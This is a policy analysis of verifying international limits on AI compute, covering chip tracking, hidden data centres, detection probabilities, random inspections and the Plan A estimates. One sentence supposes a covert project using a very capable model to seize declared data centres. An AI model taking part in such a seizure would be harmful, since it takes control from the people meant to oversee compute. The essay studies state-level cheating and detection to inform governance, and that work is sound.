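Efficiency gains strengthen the case for tracking chips. The threefold annual gain from better algorithms and the 1.6-fold gain from better chips together cut the power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 150 megawatts today would need about 6.5 megawatts in two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so power needs could fall much faster. They could also fall more slowly if an agreement restricted research and chip production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. For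 a fixed level of ability, the calculation above gives much less time.

Scher and Thiergart add that an agreement would regulate the chips themselves. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would still find many with no AI chips, and some would hold classified government networks that no state wants to open. Tracking chips from the factory avoids much of this difficulty, because fewer than 20 plants make advanced chips. This argument is strongest for factories that cooperate and weaker for SMIC, whose yield outsiders can't estimate to within a factor of two.

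The case for searching for large clusters rests partly on how developers behave. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI compute is in relatively few large data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a dozen distant sites could share a 10-gigawatt training run, but the group expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. These companies are free to choose the cheapest arrangement, whereas a government breaking an agreement would accept a more expensive one if it were harder to find.

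A better reason to expect large sites is that a secret project may have to compete. If a state wanted to overtake a rival that had a million H100e in one place, 20 small data centres wouldn't be enough, however well they worked together. This reasoning holds only while the rival keeps advancing. If an agreement kept every other country's models at today's level, a much smaller secret project could overtake them.

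Large projects also need people to make repairs. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Teague and colleagues explain that many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a part by hand. Splitting the chips among 20 sites doesn't reduce the number of repairs, and technicians have to be available at all 20.

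Researchers are harder to replace than technicians. Few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, and Barnett suggests that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Watching for recruitment would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. It would also help less if the government already employed the researchers or reassigned an existing team.

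*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to find hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, and uses satellite images as a supplement. That ranking seems right for small sites, which leave witnesses but few visible signs. I would rank satellite images higher for a cluster of 100,000 H100e, because they require neither the rival's permission nor an informant on the inside.

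Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data-centre construction. Which deserves more effort depends on the cap. A search for buildings could provide most of the verification for a ban on clusters above 100,000 H100e. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations takes only 1,000 to 10,000 H100e for a month, so a verifier has to know where the chips went.

### Using the count to limit the search

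Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would leave about a million H100e unaccounted for, and that the largest hidden cluster could therefore hold at most that many. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, is close to that size, so the limit rules out only a secret site larger than anything companies have built openly. A search would very likely find such a site anyway, because it would draw about a gigawatt.

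To lower the ceiling to 100,000 H100e, analysts would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch AI's data, compared with 78 per cent so far. An error of 1 per cent in the world total is about 200,000 H100e, twice the cluster they would be trying to rule out.

The remainder is more useful for estimating how many sites a violator would need:

**fewest hidden sites = hidden chips ÷ largest site that could escape notice**

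If a state had hidden a million H100e and could conceal up to 100,000 at each site, it would need at least ten sites. If a better search reduced the largest concealable site to 10,000, it would need at least a hundred, each with builders, technicians and a power supply. This estimate requires both methods, because the count limits how many chips there are to hide and the search limits how many can be hidden in one place.

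Site searches can also reduce the remainder, because a chip with a known owner may still be in an unknown building. ChinaTalk's best estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million H100e, with an upper bound of about 3 million. If analysts had located data centres with room for 1.2 million, the best estimate of the remainder would be 600,000 and the upper bound about 1.8 million, or about three times as high. For the total, the upper bound is only about 1.7 times the best estimate. The remainder is smaller than the total but includes all of the total's uncertainty, plus any error in the sites' estimated compute.

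Some of the missing chips will always have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so many are in warehouses or in transit at any moment. Others are in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued. Analysts can often explain an unidentified building more easily than a shortfall of 600,000 chips in a national total, because they know where the building is and can photograph it again, look up its owner and ask what it is for.

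## Detection probability and how much hidden compute is tolerable

A verifier who can't count every chip may still catch a state cheating. Suppose a state smuggles in 50,000 accelerators in 50 shipments of 1,000, and each shipment has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure. The chance that all 50 get through is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the detection probability, meaning the chance of catching at least one shipment, is about 92 per cent. On average, though, the verifier finds only two or three shipments, so the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled chips found, is just 5 per cent.

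A government deciding whether to cheat cares mostly about the probability that at least one shipment is detected, because one exposed shipment could end the agreement or bring sanctions. An analyst estimating the rival's total needs the detection rate, meaning the share of shipments that are exposed, and can't work it out from the number of exposed shipments alone. For example, the analyst would expect two exposed shipments from 40 shipments with a 5 per cent chance of exposure each, or from four with a 50 per cent chance each.

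A verifier that finds no smuggled shipments can't set an upper bound on how many got through unless it knows the probability of detecting each one. If that probability is 5 per cent, as many as 58 could have got through, at a 95 per cent confidence level. If it is 1 per cent, almost 300 could have. Epoch AI's guesses at the detection probability for chip smuggling range from 10 per cent to 60 or 80 per cent.

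The violator also chooses how to divide the chips. Five shipments of 10,000, each with the same 5 per cent chance of exposure, would cut the detection probability from 92 to 23 per cent. Larger shipments probably attract more attention, but each would need a 40 per cent chance of exposure to bring the detection probability back to 92 per cent.

### When one discovery leads to another

Real shipments share brokers, shell companies and officials, so they tend to succeed or fail together rather than independently. The effect on detection depends on what they share. All four cases in the table start from 50 shipments with an average 5 per cent chance of exposure.

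| How exposure works | Chance of catching at least one shipment | Average share of chips exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Each shipment has an independent 5% chance | 92% | 5% |
| The violator's security is either perfect or poor, with even odds (0% or 10% per shipment) | 50% | 5% |
| A single informant, with a 5% chance of defecting, knows about everything | 5% | 5% |
| As in the first row, but each discovery exposes the other nine shipments by the same broker | 92% | 40% |

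A competent government could make the middle rows more likely by using one disciplined organisation with few members. The verifier would then be far less likely to catch anything, even though the average detection rate would be the same, and would be badly overconfident if it assumed that detections were independent.

In this example, catching a repeat offender raises the detection rate eightfold, as the last row shows. Even that doesn't produce an upper bound, because a broker who never made a mistake remains undetected.

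### Random inspections

Inspectors who choose sites at random avoid this problem, because they know what share of the sites they have visited. Parshall (2026) calculates how many visits a search of the United States would take in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The targets are "islands" of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered. With cooling, an island draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes.

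Such a load would stand out on its own electricity meter because most businesses close at night. Of 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, only six have a comparably steady load. A careful violator would therefore hide each island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody notices if the host uses at least five times as much power as the island, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough.

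Inspectors then visit these hosts at random. The number of visits they need is:

**visits = candidate sites × (1 − (1 − detection probability)^(1 ÷ hidden sites)) ÷ chance that a visit to a guilty site succeeds**

A training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 130 islands. If inspectors always detect an island when they visit its site, they need about 5,300 visits over the two years for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, whereas OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes roughly 30,000 inspections a year.

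Those visits would cover only 2.3 per cent of the hosts, so inspectors would expect to find three of the 130 islands. The detection rate is lower than in the smuggling example, but this time the inspectors know it. If they found nothing, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the hosts concealed fewer than about 130 islands, or 2,100 H100s. By comparison, the top of ChinaTalk's range for chips inside China is more than a million H100e above its best estimate.

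Parshall calculates that two years is the longest worthwhile training run under a strict treaty, because a run that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake a longer one. At today's pace of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. The inspectors' yearly workload would hardly change, because a violator with less time would need more islands, and each visit would then be more likely to find one.

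Smaller violations are much harder to find. In Parshall's results for 95 per cent detection, the number of visits rises steeply as the run shrinks:

| Training run | Islands of 16 chips | Visits a year if inspectors know the island size | Visits a year if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

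The treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, two islands would be enough for such a run, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. Parshall uses the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed in the treaty's definition. A violator who needed 16-bit arithmetic would have to hide twice as many islands, which would roughly halve the visits needed for the larger runs.

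Other assumptions favour the inspectors. If a visit to a site with hidden compute succeeds only half the time, because the operator disguises the racks or moves them before inspectors arrive, the number of visits rises from 2,649 to 5,297. Parshall also assumes that electricity data expose every island whose host is too small. A crude test on 804 real meters missed about a fifth of such islands, and adding those sites back to the pool would almost double the number of visits again. This correction is rough because the test comes from an appendix that Parshall describes as AI-written, and most of the meters were on campuses.

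Utilities have caught hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, from perhaps 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent with smart meters and by comparing the power that entered its lines with the power it billed. But that comparison finds only unpaid electricity, so it would miss an island that pays its share of the host's bill.

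A rival state would be a much harder target than a cannabis grower. Parshall's estimates depend on trustworthy meters, and in China the agency reading them would answer to the government under suspicion. The analysis also leaves out private power generation and counts only American buildings. China has more heavy industry, so it may have more places to hide compute.

Access matters most, because the 95 per cent chance of detection applies only to sites that inspectors can include in the draw. If a tenth of the hosts are military sites that inspectors can't enter, and the state puts every island there, inspectors would find nothing even if they visited all the other hosts.

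People who work at the sites might also expose them. Parshall estimates that each island needs a hands-on repair about once a year, which would keep one or two technicians busy across 130 sites. Electricians and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment. If each of the 130 sites had an independent 2 per cent chance of producing an informant, the chance of at least one would be 93 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programmes for this reason. A government that used only state companies and vetted staff could make each site less likely to produce an informant and the sites' chances less independent.

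### How likely does detection have to be?

Parshall takes a condition for deterrence from a textbook on inspections by Avenhaus and Canty. A rational state cheats only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is smaller than the gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping. Rearranging gives the detection probability that a verifier needs:

**cheating doesn't pay if detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

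If the gain and the penalty are equal, a detection probability above 50 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the verifier needs 91 per cent. A government might believe that a secret frontier model would bring lasting military superiority, and value that at 100 times the cost of sanctions. Deterring it would take a detection probability of more than 99 per cent. The 92 per cent in the smuggling example would deter only a state whose gain is less than about 12 times the penalty.

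Random inspections can reach a higher detection probability with modestly more effort. Parshall estimates that going from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 1.4 times as many visits. An intelligence service can't raise its detection probability in the same way, because it can't increase the number of defectors at will.

The alternative is a harsher penalty. Participants in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together, disagreed about whether that would work. One put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at more than 70 per cent, and thought other powers would then bomb it. At 70 per cent, a state can expect to lose by cheating if the gain is less than 2.3 times the penalty, and bombing is a severe penalty. The same person expected both governments to be too afraid of AI to cheat.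 Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower cap, and each could still gain an advantage by exceeding it.

That reply seems right about the incentive, because the formula uses the gain from exceeding the cap, and a stricter cap leaves more to gain. The formula also uses the detection probability as the violator sees it, so secret intelligence deters only those who suspect it exists.

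Suspicion alone also doesn't count as being caught. A state might avoid the penalty altogether if it could keep its rival in the kind of doubt that still surrounds Megaspeed's missing chips.

A secret data centre could finish a large run before it is found. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within two years, and the chance of discovery is the same each day it stays hidden. Their chance of finding it in the first 58 days is only about 21 per cent. In that time, 500,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations.

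### What nuclear inspectors count as too much

Nuclear safeguards specify how much material may go missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets a time limit for detecting a loss of that size, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the loss within about a month.

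A compute agreement could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run before the verifier was likely to notice. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the amounts would be:

| Limit on a training run | Significant quantity if detection takes a month | Significant quantity if detection takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 960 H100e | 80 H100e |
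| 10²⁵ operations | 9,600 H100e | 800 H100e |
| 10²⁶ operations | 96,000 H100e | 8,000 H100e |
| 10²⁷ operations | 960,000 H100e | 80,000 H100e |

Faster detection makes more hidden compute tolerable. A verifier who cut detection time from a year to a month could accept 12 times as many undeclared chips. Sales records do little to speed up detection, because companies publish them quarterly or yearly, and the smuggling cases of 2025 took many months to become public.

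Inspectors compare the significant quantity with "material unaccounted for", the difference between the stock that a plant's material balance predicts and the stock they measure. The difference is rarely zero, even at a plant where no material has been diverted, because of measurement error. Inspectors can have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a missing significant quantity, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, only if the standard error of the difference is no more than about 30 per cent of that quantity.

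Large nuclear plants can fail this test. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras, which can reveal tampering that weighing would not detect.

Outside estimates of China's chips fail by a wider margin. ChinaTalk's range for chips inside the country, about 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e, corresponds to a standard error of roughly 560,000. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations and a year to detect a violation, the error would have to be below about 24,000, so the estimate is 23 times too imprecise. With a month to detect a violation, it would be only twice too imprecise. That is the most favourable combination in the table, but it assumes that analysts could update a national estimate every month.

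The comparison makes chip estimates look more reliable than they are in one respect. Nuclear inspectors work inside a plant that has declared its stock, and they measure both what arrives and what remains. Analysts of China's compute have only an estimate of what arrived, with no measured closing stock. The chips they call unaccounted for are mostly ordinary commercial chips whose owners they can't identify.

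### The hidden compute in Plan A

The AI Futures Project made the most explicit estimate of how much compute a state could hide under a serious agreement. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary, reports that the project expects the two countries to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

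The project's supplement on covert programmes estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently too. The range is an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of more than 1.4 per cent, so a verifier who wanted 95 per cent confidence would need a higher ceiling.

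In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly 200 million. Applying the full interval to the same world total gives a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

These figures are shares of the world's compute, so they look smaller than they would as shares of China's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in audited sites. But if China has a tenth of the world's compute and all the hidden chips are China's, hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's stock means hiding 15 per cent of China's, which would leave 85 per cent in audited sites.

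Smuggling has already moved a larger share of compute than Plan A allows for. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled, which is about 1.4 to 8 per cent of the 20.2 million in its ownership data for the end of 2025. The bottom of that range is at the top of Plan A's range.

Smugglers, however, operated under very different conditions from Plan A's violator. They had more than two years, faced patchy enforcement and sold mainly to companies that wanted to use the chips openly. The violator has one year and faces a government that has made enforcement a priority, but it is a state that can use its own factories and officials. Some smuggling also produced strong evidence, including an indictment, so not all of it would count as undetected in Plan A's sense.

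The low percentages in Plan A depend heavily on American policies that don't yet exist, and on a world compute stock about ten times that of 2025. In absolute terms, the top of Plan A's interval is well above the top of Epoch AI's. A negotiator who treats 1.4 per cent as a general limit on what a state can hide is assuming that the enforcement has already worked.

Whether 500,000 hidden H100e are tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. They could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 1.4 hours, one of 10²⁶ (more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took) in six days, and one of 10²⁷ in 58 days. Hidden compute on this scale would be a failure of verification under any of the proposed limits on training runs.

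The AI Futures Project accepts the risk because it judges the hidden stock relative to the declared one. According to Alexander's summary, a covert project with the full 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The plan is to finish the most important safety work before then.

### Better algorithms shrink the margin

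Any amount of hidden compute that is tolerable now will eventually become too much, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many different tests on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. It then uses data on training compute to separate the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the study found that reaching the same ability takes roughly six times less training compute each year. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate of a factor of three.

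The rate could be higher for a project that is only catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with less compute than any before them. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including the effect of improvements made after the main training run.

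A comment on the article's forum version argues that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive that result. Their developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Without these two models, the commenter expects a figure close to earlier estimates. The objection is a good reason not to use 60 as a forecast. But a cheating state would also be catching up with earlier developers, so if the first models to cross a dangerous threshold are inefficient, it too will be able to match them with much less compute.

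An agreement could also slow algorithmic progress. Parshall, following Rahman, assumes that algorithms would improve by only 50 per cent a year under a strict treaty. The table starts from 80,000 H100e, the significant quantity for a limit of 10²⁷ operations and detection within a year. It shows how much of that compute would remain tolerable at each rate of algorithmic improvement.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After one year | After two years | After three years |
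|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 53,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 times | 27,000 | 8,900 | 3,000 |
| 6 times | 13,000 | 2,200 | 370 |
| 16 times | 5,000 | 310 | 20 |
| 60 times | 1,300 | 22 | Under 1 |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, a verifier who could only just find a large data centre at the start would have to find a few dozen servers three years later. No method of counting chips from purchases could keep up. The calculation assumes that a fixed level of ability is dangerous and that the covert project gets every improvement as soon as it exists, which is the cautious assumption for a verifier.

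A covert project might not manage such gains alone, because research on algorithms also takes compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress on the premise that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. On that premise, a project with few chips trains smaller models and also discovers fewer algorithmic improvements. However, their model assumes that a runaway improvement in software alone can't happen, so it can't be used to estimate the likelihood of the outcome that many supporters of a cap want to prevent.

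### Keeping the cheat behind

Plan A addresses algorithmic progress by letting the declared stock grow. Both countries would hold back new algorithms and advance mainly by adding audited chips, because a covert project can copy an algorithmic idea but not a data centre.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the algorithms. If a project has 400 times less compute than its rivals, its software has to become 400 times more efficient before it can train what they could train at the outset. The time this takes is:

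**years to catch up = ln(declared compute ÷ hidden compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain from algorithms)**

Algorithmic gains of 1.5 times a year would close the gap between 500,000 H100e and 200 million in about 15 years. Gains of 3 times a year would take 5.5 years, and gains of 6 times would take 3.3. The AI Futures Project uses a much more detailed model, but its estimate of more than a decade is plausible only if the covert project's algorithms improve by less than a factor of about 1.8 a year. Meanwhile, the declared models would also improve, since the plan raises the permitted level over time, so the covert project would be catching up to a level its rivals had already passed.

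Critics in the online discussion doubt that governments could slow algorithmic progress that much. One thinks regulators could slow it by at most a factor of two, because they would be understaffed and national agencies would tolerate small breaches by their own companies. If a sixfold gain took two years instead of one, the covert project would close the gap in under seven years.

Plan A also requires developers to publish their research ideas, which a covert project could read. Plan A predicts that publication will discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since rivals would get them too. According to one participant, a member of the Plan A team has since agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

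A large declared stock is also dangerous because, if the agreement collapsed, each side would have far more compute to race with than it had at the start. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". A participant in the discussion adds that a covert project with a very capable model might seize a few per cent of the declared data centres and gain more chips than it had ever hidden. That participant would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, because the hidden chips would wear out in perhaps five years and their owner would have no large data centres to take over.

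A member of the AI Futures Project replied that hidden chips would matter more in such a world. A covert project with 100,000 chips gains little while its rivals have hundreds of millions, but it could gain a great deal if they have almost none. During a long pause, it might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 while nobody else made progress.

The same reasoning applies to a cap on each state's total stock. Suppose each side may hold 3 million H100e and one of them hides another 500,000. The honest side has only six times as much compute as the covert project, and at the rate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better algorithms make up a sixfold difference in one year.

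## What declarations and inspections would add to intelligence

Without an agreement, analysts have to estimate a rival's whole stock of chips. If an agreement requires each state to declare what it holds, analysts can look for evidence that contradicts the rival's declaration. Proof that the rival holds one unlisted batch of chips would show that the declaration is false, even if nobody knows the true total.

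The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires such a register within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days. The register covers every cluster above 16 H100e and lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. This rule should prevent disputes like the one over weapons that Iraq had destroyed without keeping records.

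### Checking a declaration of 2.5 million H100e

Suppose China declares 2.5 million H100e: 450,000 imported legally, 650,000 smuggled in and 1.4 million made domestically. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside the country range from about 1.15 to 3.0 million, so the declared total is believable, but it would be just as believable if China were hiding another 500,000.

Serial numbers allow a much more precise check. Nvidia should be able to list the chips it sold to Chinese customers. If it sold 1.5 million H20s and the register contains 1.4 million, inspectors can ask about the specific 100,000 chips that are missing, which provide about 15,000 H100e. Some may have failed, and others may be in clusters too small to require registration, but China would have to account for each one.

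Nvidia's records help less with smuggled chips because they list the wrong owner. For these chips, the verifier needs serial numbers from shipments that investigators have confirmed. The table assumes that China declares or hides each smuggled batch as a whole, that all batches are the same size, and that the verifier knows about a random selection of them.

| Smuggled batches the verifier knows | Chance of catching China if it hides a fifth of its batches | Most smuggled compute China could be hiding if it has declared every known batch (95% confidence) |
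|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 1.1 million H100e |
| 10 | 89% | 230,000 H100e |
| 29 | 99.8% | 71,000 H100e |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 20,000 H100e |

Three batches might reveal cheating, but they set almost no limit on how much an apparently honest state could be hiding. About 30 would give the verifier a useful upper bound. By comparison, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is more than 900,000 H100e above its median.

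All of this depends on China not knowing which batches the verifier knows about. The best-documented shipments are in public indictments. A government that wanted to cheat would declare every chip in the Super Micro case and hide shipments that no prosecutor or journalist has mentioned, so every published batch would match the register.

Serial numbers may help inspectors estimate how many chips have been made in China. If Huawei numbers its chips in order and inspectors read 1,000 chosen at random, the highest number will usually be within half a per cent of the total made. Hidden chips leave gaps in the sequence, so the method can work even if inspectors see only declared ones. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. But a manufacturer can easily give secret chips a separate series, so the method is most reliable for chips made before anyone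 had a reason to disguise the numbers.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the listed chips exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's proposals suggests visits to data centres to count chips and check for tampering, perhaps modelled on the START nuclear treaties. If inspectors found every chip in a random sample of 300, they could conclude, as with tracked shipments, that no more than 1 per cent of the entries were false.

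Inspectors couldn't rely on printed labels, as the Super Micro case suggested. Allen, a CSIS analyst, has also told a congressional committee about smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other machines before an inspection. Inspectors would need to read each number electronically and have the chip perform a calculation that a replica couldn't. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could stage one or generate the video with AI.

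An honest list of several million chips will still contain mistakes, and an agreement could collapse over a typing error if it had no procedure for explaining them. Scher and colleagues therefore give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it.

### Chips acquired before the agreement

Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but for existing chips they must rely on whatever records exist. A member of MIRI's governance team expects verification to locate the "vast majority" of existing chips and effectively all new ones. They guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, and expect that number to fall as chips wear out.

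Even the bottom of that range is a serious gap under the institute's own draft treaty, because 10,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of peak speed could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The treaty also restricts research on better algorithms, partly because the institute doesn't expect controlling chips to be enough.

Long negotiations would make this baseline problem worse by giving states time to hoard. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. A government that expected a cap would have the same incentive to buy early and might have years to do it.

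Scher and colleagues want states to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before an agreement takes effect. Once it does, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The treaty text allows only 120 days for everything, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect to keep finding small clusters long after the deadline. They also acknowledge that phasing gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

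*Introducing Plan A* gives two reasons for the plan's estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the others. Alexander calls tracing existing chips "only slightly harder" than controlling new production.

Complete tracing seems optimistic. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers about 46 per cent of the world's compute, and its ownership data cover 78 per cent. Governments could trace much more by forcing distributors and cloud companies to disclose their records. But those records would trace a smuggled chip only to a buyer outside China, and Chinese authorities would probably have to trace it from there. If China is suspected of cheating, an estimate based on this tracing would depend partly on its cooperation.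 *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a defence of the plan that relies less on complete tracing. It argues that even a competent diversion programme would leave a secret project with about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

An agreement would probably also need an amnesty for chip smuggling. Declarations could reveal smuggled chips, but Chinese companies will be reluctant to list serial numbers that American prosecutors could use against their suppliers.

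### Watching the factories

New chips pass through far fewer places. Scher and colleagues would monitor the factories that make processors and memory, as well as packaging, testing and assembly, and would halt production at any plant where monitoring wasn't feasible. MIRI suggests installing cameras, counting components at several stages, and checking that the factory properly disposes of defective ones. Plan A would also send auditors to the factories and let the factories ship only to licensed customers.

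Access to the rejected dies would let inspectors check reported yield, which outside analysts have been unable to do. If SMIC understated its yield as in the earlier example, reporting 30 per cent instead of 40, then 10 of every 70 dies it wrote off would work. Inspectors who tested 30 randomly chosen rejects would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one working die. A single working die could be an honest mistake, so they would need to test more before making an accusation, but a few hundred should be enough.

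Inspectors would have to count inside the factory, because watching the gate would be less reliable. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the exits of former missile factories for 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles. A standard container of 25 wafers, which one person can lift, holds about 2,000 Ascend dies. At a 40 per cent yield, that is enough for about 300 finished 910Cs after packaging losses.

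### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

Because hidden chips won't be in places that a state has opened to routine inspection, the draft treaty lets a state request a challenge inspection of any suspected site. Once the treaty's executive council approves, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. It would be very difficult to remove a thousand servers under those conditions, but the owner of two servers might get them out before the watch began.

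The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Parshall's random search for small clusters needed more than 2,600 visits a year to detect a run of 10²⁶ operations, so these inspections would have to follow good tips. If one tip in seven were correct, 20 inspections would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site. In Parshall's example, a randomly chosen site has about a one in 1,800 chance of containing hidden chips, so intelligence would have to improve the odds roughly 250-fold. That is demanding, but analysts could do it without knowing the country's total compute.

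The suspected state could also block an inspection. Approval requires consensus on the executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A Chinese veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation, since any government might want to keep foreign inspectors out of a military site.

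Many of the tips would have to come from insiders. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, and cancels any contract that forbids reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programmes because they need no new technology, but say it is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal those people are.

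### How complete could the accounting be?

Optimists emphasise how few companies make advanced chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to verify agreements and argues that investing now would reduce the cost of these methods and the security concerns they raise. MIRI sees lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than physical impossibility, at least for now. The optimists' case is strong for chips that TSMC makes under an agreement, but weaker for chips that already exist and for those made by SMIC, whose output an American verifier would most need to count.

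Other researchers treat undeclared stocks as an unsolved problem that must be dealt with first. Much technical work on verification concerns what chips in known data centres are doing. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP points out that these techniques work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat the search for hidden sites and scattered chips as a separate task, and they also say it is unclear how effective national intelligence would be. This view is hard to dispute for a limit on training runs, because a state could break such a limit with a small hidden stock.

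IFP recommends that, without waiting for an agreement, US intelligence agencies start finding out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. The agencies would combine intercepts, informants, satellite and infrared images, and their own accounts of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. It worries most that rapid progress could push governments into a deal before better verification technology exists. It notes that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

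The baseline problem is a good reason to follow this advice, because analysts can't go back in 2029 to question a dealer who was selling chips in 2026. The same information would also help enforce export controls if no agreement followed. However, it might not persuade other governments. Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify national intelligence, and after the mistakes over Iraq, those governments would have reason to ask for proof.

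### Protecting sources

Revealing proof can make later violations harder to detect, because smugglers and governments adapt once they learn how investigators work. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises the August 2025 report that first made the hidden trackers public. Since that report, competent smugglers have known to search the packaging for trackers.

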